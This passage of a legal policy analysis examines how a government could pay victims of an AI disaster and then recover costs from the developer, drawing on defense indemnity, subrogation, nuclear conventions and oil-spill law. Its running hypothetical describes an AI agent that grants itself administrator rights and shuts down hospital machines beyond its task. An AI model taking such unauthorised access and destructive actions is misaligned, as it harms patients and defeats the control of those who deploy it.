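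| (d) | Withdraws part of the cover after willful misconduct or lack of good faith by a principal official |
| (e) | Lets the contractor indemnify subcontractors on the same terms, with written approval |
| (f) | Keeps the promise in force after the contract ends, requires the agency head to find each amount "just and reasonable", and lets the government pay victims directly |
| (g) | Requires the contractor to report claims, hand over papers and follow the government's directions |
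| (h) | Lets the government control or assist the defense and settlement of claims |

Paragraph (c) also prevents a contractor from shifting costs to the government by cutting its insurance later. Paragraph (b) includes loss of use of property, which could help a hospital whose computers still worked but could not be used for nine days.

Paragraph (d) withdraws cover for damage to the contractor's own property and for the government's own claims against the contractor. Suppose the developer had supplied its agent under this clause and its chief executive had acted willfully. Suppose also that the outage had destroyed $2 billion of government equipment and $1 billion of the developer's, in addition to the $40 billion of losses to patients and businesses. The developer would lose its cover for the $3 billion, but the government would still have to cover the $40 billion, minus anything insurance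 paid.

The government also appears to give up subrogation, the usual way of getting that money back. Paragraph (d) withdraws cover for government claims, except those "arising through subrogation". So if the government sued in the families' place and won $25 billion, it would owe the developer $25 billion under the indemnity.

### How the clause worked in Iraq

A dispute from the Iraq war tested part of this reading. In March 2003 the Army hired Kellogg Brown & Root Services (KBR) to restore Iraq's oil production and included the clause in the contract. American and British soldiers who guarded the company's staff at a water treatment plant later sued, alleging that KBR's negligence and wrongdoing had exposed them to a toxic chemical. One jury, in Oregon, awarded $85.2 million in 2012, which the trial court cut to $81 million. An appeals court threw out the judgment because the Oregon court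 had no jurisdiction over acts in Iraq.

KBR wanted the Army to cover more than $30 million in legal costs. The Army replied that it had never intended to pay for the contractor's own misconduct, and cited the trial court's finding that the company had concealed the danger. In *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc* (2015), Administrative Judge Delman of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for military contracts, ruled for the company. The board assumed for the sake of argument that KBR had committed misconduct, and held that paragraph (d) still did not bar indemnity for third-party claims. *KBR May Be Abusing Indemnification Provision in Iraq Contract*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, likewise described the indemnity as applying even to willful misconduct.

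The ruling is good authority that third-party claims stay covered. It does not settle whether the government could recover afterwards, since the Army had refused to pay and had no payment to recover. A government lawyer might try to avoid subrogation by suing for breach of contract and treating the $40 billion as the government's own loss. The contractor would answer that this would take back everything promised in paragraph (b). That answer seems stronger, because the exception for subrogation would serve little purpose if the government could recover the same money through a contract claim.

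The requirement that a payment be "just and reasonable" gives the government a possible but narrow ground for refusing to pay, because the agency head must judge the amount. A $5 million settlement for a minor injury might fail that test, but a fair settlement would probably pass however badly the contractor had behaved.

The clause allows the government to pay victims quickly by settling claims before trial and sending the money straight to the people harmed. Direct payment would matter if the developer were insolvent and its other creditors wanted the money. But the government may choose not to do this. When KBR asked for help with the soldiers' lawsuits, the Army said its policy was to remain neutral. The board ruled almost five years after KBR asked the Army to acknowledge the indemnity.

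In another, much longer case, Boeing sought indemnity under missile contracts from 1966 to 1973 for pollution at a subcontractor's plant and related lawsuits. According to Younger (2011), in *The Boeing Company*, an Air Force official approved the clause for one contract in August 1971, unaware that Nixon had reserved such approvals for higher officials the month before. Forty years later the board declined to rule out the government's argument that he had lacked the authority. Contractors can at least enforce a valid promise. According to Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Found Over 85-804 Indemnification Clause Breach Claims*, the board had ruled earlier in the same dispute that it could hear such claims, partly because the clauses would otherwise be "illusory".

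The protection is therefore stronger for contractors than for victims. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), a federal inquiry, concluded that victims of a catastrophe in a government program needed prompt and complete help, that contractors needed protection from uninsurable risks, and that existing law was inadequate for both.

### Whose misconduct counts

Even the limited penalty in paragraph (d) applies only to misconduct by principal officials. They are the directors, officers, managers and other representatives who supervise or direct substantially all of one of the following:

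- the contractor's business
- its operations at a plant or other separate location where it performs the contract
- a "separate and complete major industrial operation" connected with the contract

An AI developer's chief executive would qualify. An engineer who switched off the agent's safety controls to meet a deadline would not, even if the act was deliberate. The head of safety testing probably wouldn't either, because that person directs one function rather than a whole site. If the developer did all its contract work in one office, that office's manager could qualify. The third category is hard to apply to software, and a court would have to decide whether training a model counts as an industrial operation.

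A narrow list of people whose misconduct counts against the company protects it from losing its cover because of one rogue employee, but it also rewards senior managers for staying ignorant. If a team leader doesn't pass on alarming test results, it is harder to show that a principal official willfully ignored them. A recovery statute for AI could reduce this problem by listing anyone with the power to approve or stop a model's release, whatever their job title. The launch statute refers only to misconduct "by the licensee", so a court would have to decide which employees' acts count as the company's.

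### Whether an AI developer could get the defense indemnity

An AI developer could probably qualify for indemnity on some defense contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*, the head of the agency must approve the indemnity, and officials must find that it would help the national defense. The developer must also show that the contract's unusually hazardous risks could create liability beyond the financial protection reasonably available, which might be easy because insurers are withdrawing from AI.

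The government has interpreted national defense broadly. In April 2020 the White House allowed the Department of Veterans Affairs to use the law for contracts to fight the coronavirus (Maynard, 2020, *Presidential Memorandum Grants VA Authority to Indemnify COVID-19 Contractors*).

Each contract defines its own unusually hazardous risks, so no fixed list would rule out AI. Boeing's contracts covered missile explosions and, in later versions, toxic materials. KBR's covered fires, chemical releases and even equipment failure. A Pentagon contract for AI agents could cover, for example, an agent breaking into computers outside its assigned network.

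Other rules might apply to part of the work. If the Pentagon paid a developer to research a new model, a separate law on research contracts, 10 U.S.C. 3861, could govern the indemnity. *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS), would then limit Public Law 85-804 to work that 10 U.S.C. 3861 doesn't cover. An AI tool for detecting terrorist attacks could need further review, because Congress has created separate liability protection for anti-terrorism technology.

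No agency appears to have publicly given an AI developer this indemnity, and no one seems to have published a proposal to do so. The indemnity would not cover the hospital outage if the hospitals had bought the agent commercially, because the losses would not come from a risk defined in a defense contract.

The regulation forbids agencies from using their powers under Public Law 85-804 in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity". A rewritten version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY act*, keeps the indemnity but omits that prohibition. The rewritten version still requires a statement that the contractor is complying with the government's safety rules, but this is of limited use for an AI developer because few binding federal safety rules for AI exist.

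### Choosing between exclusion and recourse

A government has reasons to pay and bear the loss when it is the customer. The US government wanted Iraq's oil wells repaired during a war, chose the work and knew the danger was extraordinary. It could inspect the contractor's work and withhold future contracts. A government that neither ordered nor supervised a commercial AI agent has much less reason to protect the developer from the consequences of willful misconduct.

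The better argument for exclusion is that it protects taxpayers. In the hospital example, it saves them $15 billion even if the state would have recovered as much as it could in court. The state also never has to raise $40 billion and then sue the developer. Exclusion might also make large customers more careful. A hospital chain that would lose its cover if the developer misbehaved might demand to see test results before buying the agent.

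Patients have no such power, since few would know which AI agent their hospital used. A legislature could exclude large customers' business losses and still pay for deaths and injuries. That would keep some pressure on customers, although a small clinic couldn't investigate an AI developer any better than a patient could.

Exclusion also brings back the delay that pay-and-recover is meant to avoid. The families might wait years for the money, even if the investigation eventually found that the developer was only careless and the cover applied. If the investigation mistakenly found willfulness, they would lose the cover altogether, whereas under pay-and-recover that mistake would harm only the developer.

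Paying innocent victims and then recovering the money from the developer is better than excluding their claims, though the cover can still exclude the developer's own losses. The defense clause already makes this distinction, as does Britain's law on self-driving cars. An AI scheme could borrow the clause's insurance requirement and its power to pay victims directly, but it would have to drop the protection against subrogation. Otherwise the state would pay the $40 billion and have no effective way to reach the developer's $25 billion.

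## Giving the state a legal right to recover

Paying a victim does not automatically give the payer a claim against whoever caused the harm. In 1944 a Standard Oil truck hit an American soldier in Los Angeles. The government paid for his hospital care and his wages while he was off duty, then sued the oil company for the money, less than $200. In *United States v. Standard Oil Co.* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to create a right of recovery without Congress, which did not create one until the Medical Care Recovery Act of 1962.

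After the hospital outage, the state would try to recover about 200 million times as much. It could rely on subrogation, an assignment of the victims' claims, a repayment clause in an indemnity agreement with the developer, or statutory recourse.

| Route | What the state must prove | Defenses the developer keeps | When time runs out | Whether a cap on liability to victims binds the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
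| Subrogation | Each victim's case | Everything it could have used against the victim | Normally when the victim's own time would have run out | Yes |
| Assignment | Each victim's case, and a valid transfer of the claim | The same, plus objections to the transfer | As for subrogation | Yes |
| Clause in an indemnity agreement | That it paid, and that the developer did what the clause describes | Contract defenses, such as a dispute over the wording | When the period for contract claims ends, six years for the US government | Usually not, but it depends on how broadly the legislature worded the cap |
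| Statutory recourse | That it paid, and that the developer's conduct met the trigger | Only those the statute leaves | Whenever the statute provides | Not if the statute rules it out |

### Taking over the victims' claims

Courts already allow insurers to use subrogation, so a state could rely on it with little new legislation. But the state would have to win the victims' cases. If a patient died in intensive care, for example, the state would have to show that the developer was at fault, that its fault helped cause the death, and what the family lost.

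The state would also be bound by any unfavorable terms the victim had accepted. Suppose the state paid a hospital chain $300 million for nine days of lost business, and the chain had accepted terms like OpenAI's, which limit liability to the previous twelve months' fees. If those fees were $2 million, the state could recover only $2 million of the $300 million. Some courts, including New York's, disregard such limits when a company was grossly negligent. In those courts, the state would have to prove gross negligence to recover the rest, even if the legislature had intended ordinary negligence to be enough.

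Courts also tend to refuse subrogation to a "volunteer", meaning someone who paid without a duty to pay or an interest of their own to protect. If a legislature had promised nothing before the outage and voted $40 billion afterwards out of sympathy, the developer could argue that the state was a volunteer. That argument is much weaker if the state promised in advance to pay.

In an assignment, the victim deliberately transfers the claim, usually by signing a document in return for payment. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses one when it settles with the victim of an uninsured driver. The document can require the victim to hand over records and give evidence, and it stops the victim from settling separately with the developer. But many US states won't enforce the assignment of a personal injury claim, a rule that grew out of old fears about trade in lawsuits. A statute could override that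 rule, or it could transfer the claims automatically, so that the state also wouldn't have to collect several hundred thousand signatures.

An assignment can also be worth more than subrogation, which normally lets the payer recover no more than it paid. In *Yorkshire Insurance v Nisbet Shipping* (1961), insurers had paid £72,000 for a ship that sank after a collision with a Canadian warship. The owner later recovered about £127,000 from the Canadian government because the pound had been devalued, but the English court let the insurers have only their £72,000. By contrast, a state that paid victims $30 billion toward $40 billion of losses could take an assignment of their whole $40 billion claim and pass any surplus back to them. This would help only if the developer were richer than the one in the example.

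Neither route restarts the time limit for suing. California allows two years for most claims over injury or death. If a patient died there in March 2028 and the fund did not settle with the family until 2031, the claim could have expired before the state acquired it. State deadlines generally don't bind the federal government on claims that were still valid when it acquired them, but it cannot sue on a claim that had already expired. In *Guaranty Trust Co. v. United States* (1938), the Soviet Union had assigned the federal government a claim to a deposit that a New York bank once held for the Russian government. The federal government sued the bank and lost because the time limit had passed before the assignment.

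### Creating a separate debt

A repayment clause in an indemnity agreement avoids most of these problems. In return for the indemnity, the developer promises to repay the state under certain conditions, such as if the developer released the agent against the advice of its own testers. The state then sues for breach of that promise. It doesn't have to prove how each patient died if the developer has agreed to accept any reasonable settlement as the amount due.

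The developer could still dispute what the clause meant or whether the official who signed it had the authority to, as the Air Force did with Boeing's indemnity. It could also argue that the state had broken the agreement first, for instance by settling claims without the promised consultation.

The main weakness of a contract clause is that it binds only the companies that sign it. The state could not use it to recover money from a developer that had never asked for public cover, or from a company that took a freely downloadable model, removed its safeguards and sold it to hospitals. Developers can also try to negotiate a weaker clause in each agreement, and a government that badly wants a developer's AI may accept one.

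A statute can let the state recover from every company it covers, whether or not the company signed anything. But a statutory right can still be weak. Britain's law on self-driving cars gives the insurer a statutory claim, but the insurer must still prove what the injured pedestrian would have had to prove. To be worth more than subrogation, the state's right must depend on its payment and the developer's conduct, not on whether any particular victim could have won.

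### When a cap protects the developer

Legislatures sometimes limit what an industry owes after an accident, usually so that companies can get insurance and investment. The Price-Anderson Act, the model for Allen's proposed AI backstop, sets such a limit for reactor accidents. A legislature that copied the whole Act for AI would therefore cap liability as well as provide public money.

If the state relied on subrogation, the cap would also limit what the state could recover, because victims cannot pass on a right they never had. The table assumes that the state has paid $40 billion, that it wins in court and that nobody else is claiming the developer's $25 billion.

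| Developer's liability to victims | State recovers by subrogation | Public cost | State recovers by separate statutory recourse | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | $25 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Capped at $10 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Abolished | $0 | $40 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |

The state could recover less than the second row shows. If the developer's insurers had already paid victims $10 billion, those payments would have used up the cap, and the state would recover nothing through subrogation.

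A developer might object that if the Treasury can recover $25 billion from it, a $10 billion cap has no purpose, since it raised money and set its prices on the understanding that a disaster could cost it no more than the cap. This objection is reasonable if the state can recover from a developer that did nothing wrong, but much weaker if recovery depends on bad conduct, because a careful developer then keeps the whole benefit of the cap. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 similarly limits what a shipowner owes after a spill, unless the owner caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules.

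### When the state has insured the developer

An insurer normally cannot use subrogation against its own customer for a loss that the policy covers. The English starting point is *Simpson & Co v Thomson* (1877), in which two ships belonging to the same man collided and one sank. Its insurers paid him, then tried to claim in his place against the owner of the ship at fault. The House of Lords held that they had no claim, because he could not have sued himself.

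New York's highest court stated the broader rule in *Pennsylvania General Insurance Co. v. Austin Powder Co.* (1986), after a leased truck carrying explosives caught fire and exploded. The truck owner's insurance also covered Austin Powder, the company leasing the truck. The insurer tried to recover from Austin Powder by using the owner's rights, including its right to indemnity under the lease. The court barred recovery for the loss the policy covered. Otherwise an insurer could take a premium for bearing a risk and then pass the loss back to its customer. It might also defend its customer half-heartedly if it hoped to sue that customer later.

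A state that has indemnified an AI developer is in a similar position to that insurer. It has promised to cover the hospital patients' claims, so if it brings those claims against the developer, the developer can raise that promise as a defense. The standard indemnity clause in US defense contracts appears to go further and protect the contractor from the government's own subrogated claims.

*Austin Powder* also shows why a general promise of repayment may not be enough. The company had made an express promise, but to the truck's owner. An AI developer's promise to indemnify the hospitals would likewise give the state a poor basis for a claim. The developer should owe the repayment directly to the state, and the indemnity itself should say so. English judges increasingly base the rule on what the parties must have intended, so clear wording may override it. A statute can override it in any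 case.

The rule applies only to the risk the insurer took on. If the state's indemnity excluded willful misconduct, the developer could not use it to block a claim for that misconduct. But the exclusion would also release the state from its promise to pay, which is the problem pay-and-recover is meant to solve.

A legislature might try to avoid the difficulty by promising compensation to victims and nothing to the developer, who would then not be an insured party in any ordinary sense. This structure is better, but an industry levy could undermine it. In *Mark Rowlands Ltd v Berni Inns Ltd* (1985), a tenant carelessly started a fire that destroyed a building. The landlord held the insurance, but the tenant had contributed to its cost through the rent, and the Court of Appeal held that the insurer could not recover from the tenant. An AI developer that had paid $200 million a year into a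 compensation fund would surely make the same argument. The statute should therefore say that paying the levy does not protect a developer from recovery.

### What the nuclear conventions allow

These issues all arise in nuclear law, which combines channeling, limits on liability and public money. The treaties cover two kinds of recovery that are easy to confuse. An operator that has compensated victims may want to recover money from someone else, such as the maker of a faulty valve, and a state that has contributed public money may want it back from the operator.

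The Paris Convention of 1960 makes a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and protects almost everyone else from liability. Under Article 6(f) of the amended text, which appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), the operator has recourse "only" in two situations. It can recover from an individual who acted, or failed to act, "with intent to cause nuclear damage", and it can recover where a contract expressly provides for recourse. The operator therefore has no claim against a valve maker that was merely careless unless their contract provides one.

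Article X of the Vienna Convention of 1963, the other main nuclear liability treaty, has the same two exceptions and requires the contract to be in writing. Austria signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, yet its own law has a similar restriction. Section 19(3) of its Atomic Liability Act, reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, allows a nuclear operator recourse only if someone caused the harm on purpose or a contract expressly provides for recourse.

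In the hospital outage, a rule like this would let the developer seek money from an employee who had sabotaged the agent, but not from a cloud company that had carelessly misconfigured it, unless the developer's contract with that company allowed it. The rule wouldn't help the state recover anything from the developer.

For that one has to look at the treaties that add public money. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022) provides up to €1.5 billion per accident in three layers:

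- at least €700 million, normally from the operator's insurance or other financial security
- public money from the country where the installation is located, up to a total of €1.2 billion
- a further €300 million from all the member countries together

Article 5 gives the countries that paid "the same right of recourse" that the operator has under Article 6(f) of the Paris Convention. They can recover from the saboteur, or from a supplier under its contract with the operator. They have no claim against an operator at fault, because the operator's right of recourse is only against others.

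The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020), the members' agreed commentary on the text, explains that countries that contribute public funds should have the same rights as an operator that contributes private funds. If an accident used all three layers, the operator could seek up to €700 million, the installation's home country up to €500 million, and the members together up to €300 million, though they could recover little of this from a lone saboteur.

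The earlier text of the Brussels convention let the home country pass laws to recover public funds from an operator at fault. The 2004 amendments, in force since January 2022, removed that option.

The option still appears in a separate treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998). Article IX(1) requires members to let the contributing countries share the operator's narrow right of recourse. Article IX(2) adds that the home country's legislation "may provide for the recovery of public funds" from the operator "if the damage results from fault on his part". This permits a claim against the operator but does not create one, so if the home country never passes the legislation, no country can recover under Article IX(2), however badly the operator behaved.

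The paragraph doesn't grade the fault either. A country could presumably allow recovery for ordinary negligence or reserve it for something worse.

| Provision | Who recovers | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Article 6(f); Vienna Article X | The operator | An individual, or the other party to a contract | The individual intended damage, or the contract expressly allows recourse |
| Brussels Article 5 | Countries that contributed public money | The same people | On the same grounds |
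| Supplementary Compensation Article IX(1) | Countries that contributed public money | The same people | On the same grounds |
| Supplementary Compensation Article IX(2) | Countries that contributed public money | The operator | The operator was at fault, and the home country's law allows recovery |

Both treaties also cover recovery by several governments. Under Article 10(c) of the Brussels convention, the country whose courts hear the case exercises the other countries' recourse rights on their behalf. Under Article IX(3) of the IAEA treaty, that country "may" do so. An international AI fund would need a similar rule. If the developer's home state had paid $30 billion toward the outage and two other countries $5 billion each, the home state could sue for the full $40 billion. It would then divide the developer's $25 billion in proportion, keeping $18.75 billion and sending $3.125 billion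 to each of the others.

Article 6(c)(ii) of the Paris Convention could cause trouble for a country that wants a separate right of recourse, because under it the operator incurs "no liability outside this Convention" for nuclear damage. An operator at fault might argue that repaying the state is such a liability. The state would answer that it is collecting a debt for money it spent on the operator's behalf. It could also rely on Article 14(c) of the Brussels convention, which lets members make their own arrangements outside the two treaties as long as these do not impose further obligations on other members' public funds. The state seems to have the better argument, but the text does not settle the question. AI has no such treaty, so a legislature capping developers' liability could avoid the dispute by stating that the cap does not apply to recourse by the state.

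### Germany's recourse law

Germany applies the Paris Convention but isn't a member of the Supplementary Compensation convention, so the state's right to recover from the operator comes from domestic law rather than Article IX(2). The details below come from the August 2021 text of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz).

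Section 34 requires the federal government to indemnify the operator against victims' claims that the operator's financial security does not cover or cannot meet. The government owes at most €2.5 billion, minus whatever the security pays.

The Act applies much of the ordinary law on liability insurance to this indemnity but leaves out section 103 of the Insurance Contract Act, which frees an insurer from paying for harm that its customer caused on purpose. The government therefore has to cover victims' claims even after deliberate wrongdoing. Under section 37, it can then recover what it paid from the operator. This is a fairly pure form of pay-and-recover, except that victims have no direct claim against the government and must claim against the operator. They don't have to prove that the operator was at fault.

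Section 37 allows recovery in four situations:

- The operator caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. If the operator is a company, the conduct must be that of its legal representative, acting in that role.
- The operator broke its duties after the accident. It must report the accident and any claims at once, supply information on request, follow the ministry's directions in negotiations and court proceedings, and generally get consent before admitting or paying a claim. The government cannot recover to the extent that the breach made no difference to the findings on damage or to what it paid.
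- The government had to pay because the operator held less financial security than the authorities had ordered.
- The operator isn't German and is based in a country outside the EU treaties and the relevant nuclear liability agreements. The government can then recover without showing any of the above.

The rule on missing security would be especially useful for AI because a breach is easy to prove. Suppose the authorities had ordered a developer to carry $2 billion of insurance and it had let half lapse. The state could recover the extra $1 billion it had to pay by producing the order and the policy, without expert evidence about how the agent worked. The duties after an accident would also matter because the state would need the developer's records.

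The rule on gross negligence is harder to use against a large company. A German company's legal representatives are normally its managing directors or management board. A law copied from section 37 might therefore fail to cover an engineer's recklessness that the board knew nothing about, as the US defense clause does.

Germany also largely avoids the problem of caps. Section 31 makes an operator's liability unlimited for ordinary accidents. Liability is capped at the level of the state's indemnity when the cause is war or an exceptional natural disaster, and other limits can apply to damage abroad. In disputes between parties liable for the same accident, Section 33 expressly protects an operator from paying more than its cap. Section 37 has no such protection and allows the government to recover up to the amount it paid, which suggests that a cap on victims' claims would not reduce the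 government's claim.

Section 37 of the Act sets no time limit for the government's own claim. Under section 32, victims have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage and who was liable, with an outer limit of thirty years from the event. The ordinary three-year period in the German Civil Code probably applies to the government's claim, but an AI statute should state the period explicitly when $25 billion is at stake.

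Section 37 is a good model for drafting, but no German reactor accident has ever tested it, so it is not evidence that a government can recover the money. Even the full €2.5 billion would cover only about 7 percent of the losses from the hospital outage at current exchange rates. For losses beyond the indemnity, German victims would have to rely on the operator's remaining assets, which the government might also be claiming under section 37.

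### What an AI statute would have to say

A recourse statute for AI would need to cover at least these points, in wording close to this:

- **The right itself.** The state may recover every payment it reasonably made under the scheme from a developer whose conduct met the trigger, whether or not the victim could have sued the developer.
- **The cap.** No limit on the developer's liability to victims applies to the state's claim, whether the limit comes from a statute, a contract or a release the victim signed.
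- **The indemnity.** No indemnity, insurance or levy under the scheme protects the developer from the state's claim, and the developer cannot charge its repayment back to the state.
- **The deadline.** The state has three years to sue from the date of each payment.

The first point removes the need to retry each victim's case. It also creates a risk of unfairness, because the state decides how much to pay but the developer ultimately pays it. A government under pressure from bereaved families could be very generous. Requiring payments to be reasonable, under rules published before any disaster, gives the developer some protection. The developer should also be able to challenge whole categories of payment, such as those based on a presumption that the outage caused every death in intensive care. It should do this in the recovery case, after the families have their money.

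The legislature should specify whether the cap on the developer's liability applies to the state's recourse claim. If one section of the statute limited the developer's liability for "all claims arising from the incident" to $10 billion and another gave the state a right of recourse, the developer would argue that the state's claim was one of those claims, and it might well win. If the legislature decides that even a reckless developer should not have to lose everything, it should set a separate limit on recourse rather than leave a court to apply the cap on victims' claims.

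The deadline is modeled on the Oil Pollution Act, which gives someone who pays a claim and takes over the claimant's rights three years from the payment to sue. Because each payment would have its own deadline, money the state paid a family in 2033 for a death in 2028 would still count toward what the developer owed.

A legislature might also want to transfer the victims' own claims to the state, in case the new right failed in court. But those claims could let the state get around the conditions on the new right. Suppose the statute allowed recourse only for gross negligence, but the state also acquired the victims' ordinary negligence claims. The state could then recover from a developer that had been merely careless, up to whatever cap applied to victims. If the legislature wants to spare such developers, the statute has to bar the state from using the transferred claims against them.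 Otherwise, the statute should say that gross negligence is required only for recovery above the cap.

The legislature also has to enact the recourse provision before the government signs its first indemnity. In the 1980s, US regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress took it away. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) that the government was liable for breaking its contracts. If a government indemnified an AI developer and added a right of recourse only after the hospitals went down, it could recover $25 billion under the new statute and then owe the developer much of it in damages.

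## Choosing how serious the developer's fault must be

The level of fault that triggers recovery determines which of a developer's mistakes the public pays for. Legislatures have set it at ordinary negligence, willful misconduct, and several levels in between.

A few more facts about the hospital outage help distinguish the levels of fault. Three weeks before the launch, a tester runs the agent on a simulated hospital network. In 3 of 40 runs, it gives itself administrator rights and shuts down machines unrelated to its task. The tester writes a memo recommending two more weeks of work, which would cost $5 million. The team lead reads the memo, suspects a bug in the simulation and puts it aside until after the launch. The executives approve the release from a summary that doesn't mention the memo. Five months later, the agent does the same thing in real hospitals.

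### Negligence

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that many courts follow, people are negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care "under all the circumstances". The main considerations are how likely the harm was, how bad it could be and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed these considerations as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

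Suppose the memo implied a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $40 billion outage, and two more weeks of work would have removed it. P × L is then $40 million, eight times the $5 million cost of the work. But if the developer added $100 million in sales lost by launching late, it would not be negligent under the same formula. The two sides would also disagree about P, since nobody knows how often an agent that misbehaves in 7.5 percent of simulated runs will bring down a real hospital.

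Courts therefore look for outside benchmarks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence. If the state can show that other developers who receive a memo like this one normally hold the release until someone has explained the result, it has most of what it needs to prove negligence. But the paper also found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so the court might have to set the standard in the same case that decides who pays $25 billion.

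The state would probably win on these facts. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so it wouldn't matter that the executives never saw the memo. The company may also have been negligent in having no rule requiring staff to send such memos to the people approving the release.

Negligence is an attractive trigger because it holds developers only to the standard of care the law already applies to everyone else. It also covers a developer that never ran the test.

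The main objection is hindsight. Once a thousand patients have died, a memo describing how it would happen looks decisive, and people forget the two hundred other memos that warned of harms that never happened. A developer could lose everything it owns over one team lead's misjudgment, in a field where experts still disagree about how much testing is enough. The state would also have grounds to sue after nearly every disaster. A backstop on those terms would still help victims, but developers would get little in return for paying a levy or accepting inspections.

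### Recovery for negligence: the swine flu program of 1976

The US government has tried a negligence trigger. In early 1976 it planned to vaccinate almost the whole population against swine flu, but the manufacturers could not get insurance. Courts had recently held makers of polio vaccine liable for failing to ensure that warnings reached patients, even when the makers had not been negligent. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3735* (1976), a file of advice to President Ford, the companies feared liability for parts of the program they did not control, since the government would set the vaccine's specifications, write the warnings and distribute the doses.

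The U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976) sent all claims for injury or death to the federal government. Victims could base their claims on any ground that local law would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability. The government could then recover from a program participant the share of its payments and litigation costs that resulted from that participant's negligence or breach of contract. It therefore kept the liability that companies had found impossible to insure and passed on only the losses that were their own fault.

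The act had useful supporting terms. A participant had to cooperate in defending claims, and a court could make an uncooperative company the defendant in place of the government. Every six months the health secretary had to report to Congress on any attempts to recover money and give detailed reasons where the government made none.

About 45 million people received the vaccine before the program stopped that December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. By October 1980, people had filed 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits, GAO reported. The government paid out more than $73 million, according to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), and appears never to have recovered any of it from a manufacturer. As of February 1979, it had not sued any manufacturer because, according to GAO (1979), no claim had progressed far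 enough to show that a manufacturer was negligent.

That may be because the manufacturers had done nothing wrong. The syndrome was an unexpected side effect, and the government was responsible for the warning that failed to mention it. But the way the government paid also made negligence less likely to come to light. In June 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, announced that people with Guillain-Barré would have to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, not that anyone had been negligent. This helped victims, but it also meant that the main group of successful claims was paid without anyone asking whether a manufacturer had been careless. An AI fund that pays without proof of fault will have the same gap unless somebody else has the job of investigating.

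The government had also paid to insure the manufacturers against its own recovery claims. The manufacturers held $230 million of cover, with $10 million in self-insurance and $220 million from insurance companies. Because the cover counted as a production cost, the government paid the full $18.7 million it cost, though it was entitled to get back any unused self-insurance. An AI developer on a government contract could likewise add the cost of insuring against recovery to its price, and an AI statute should forbid that.

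One manufacturer, Parke-Davis, did make an obvious mistake by producing vaccine against the wrong strain of flu. The government refused to use it or pay for it, which solved the problem before anyone was vaccinated and without the recovery clause.

### Gross negligence

In 1843 an English judge, Baron Rolfe, said that gross negligence was just negligence with a "vituperative epithet" added. Most US courts now distinguish it from ordinary negligence, but they disagree about how to define it.

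- **California:** the "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards of conduct.
- **New York:** conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing", or shows reckless indifference to other people's rights, at least when a company is relying on a contract that limits its liability.
- **Texas:** an extreme risk, judged objectively, of which the defendant was actually aware and to which it was consciously indifferent.

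In the memo case, a California court would ask how far the team lead had strayed from normal practice. The developer would say it ran 40 simulations, which is more than scant care. The state would answer that running a test and ignoring the result is hardly better than not running it. In Texas, the state would also have to prove that the team lead believed the danger was real, and the suspicion about a bug in the simulation might defeat the claim. If a statute used the phrase without defining it, $25 billion could depend on where the case was heard.

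Gross negligence has considerable advantages as the trigger for recovery if it is clearly defined. Developers wouldn't face ruin for ordinary mistakes, and the state wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. But whether a departure from reasonable care is "extreme" is a matter of degree, and both sides would have reason to fight over it for years because the developer would owe either all of the money or none of it.

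### Oil spills and the Deepwater Horizon

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is the most useful example of a law that uses gross negligence as a standard. The company responsible for a spill must pay for cleanup and damage even if nobody proves it was at fault, but normally only up to a limit. A federal trust fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, can pay claims that the company doesn't, and then seek the money from the company. The limit doesn't apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. In most cases, this is true whether the company itself, an employee or a contractor was at fault.

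On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted 87 days. BP's liability limit was $75 million plus the cost of cleanup. In October BP told the court that it would not rely on the limit, though it denied gross negligence. The degree of fault still mattered because another law, the Clean Water Act, used the same words to set the maximum penalty. BP faced up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if it had been grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct.

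Judge Carl Barbier, of the federal court in New Orleans, ruled against BP on September 4, 2014. Much of his reasoning concerned a safety test. Before leaving the well, the crew had to lower the pressure inside it and watch for leaks, to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping out oil and gas. The drill pipe showed high pressure when it should have shown none, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation. About an hour before the explosion, BP's supervisor on the rig discussed the result by phone with a BP engineer in Houston, and neither ordered another test or stopped the work.

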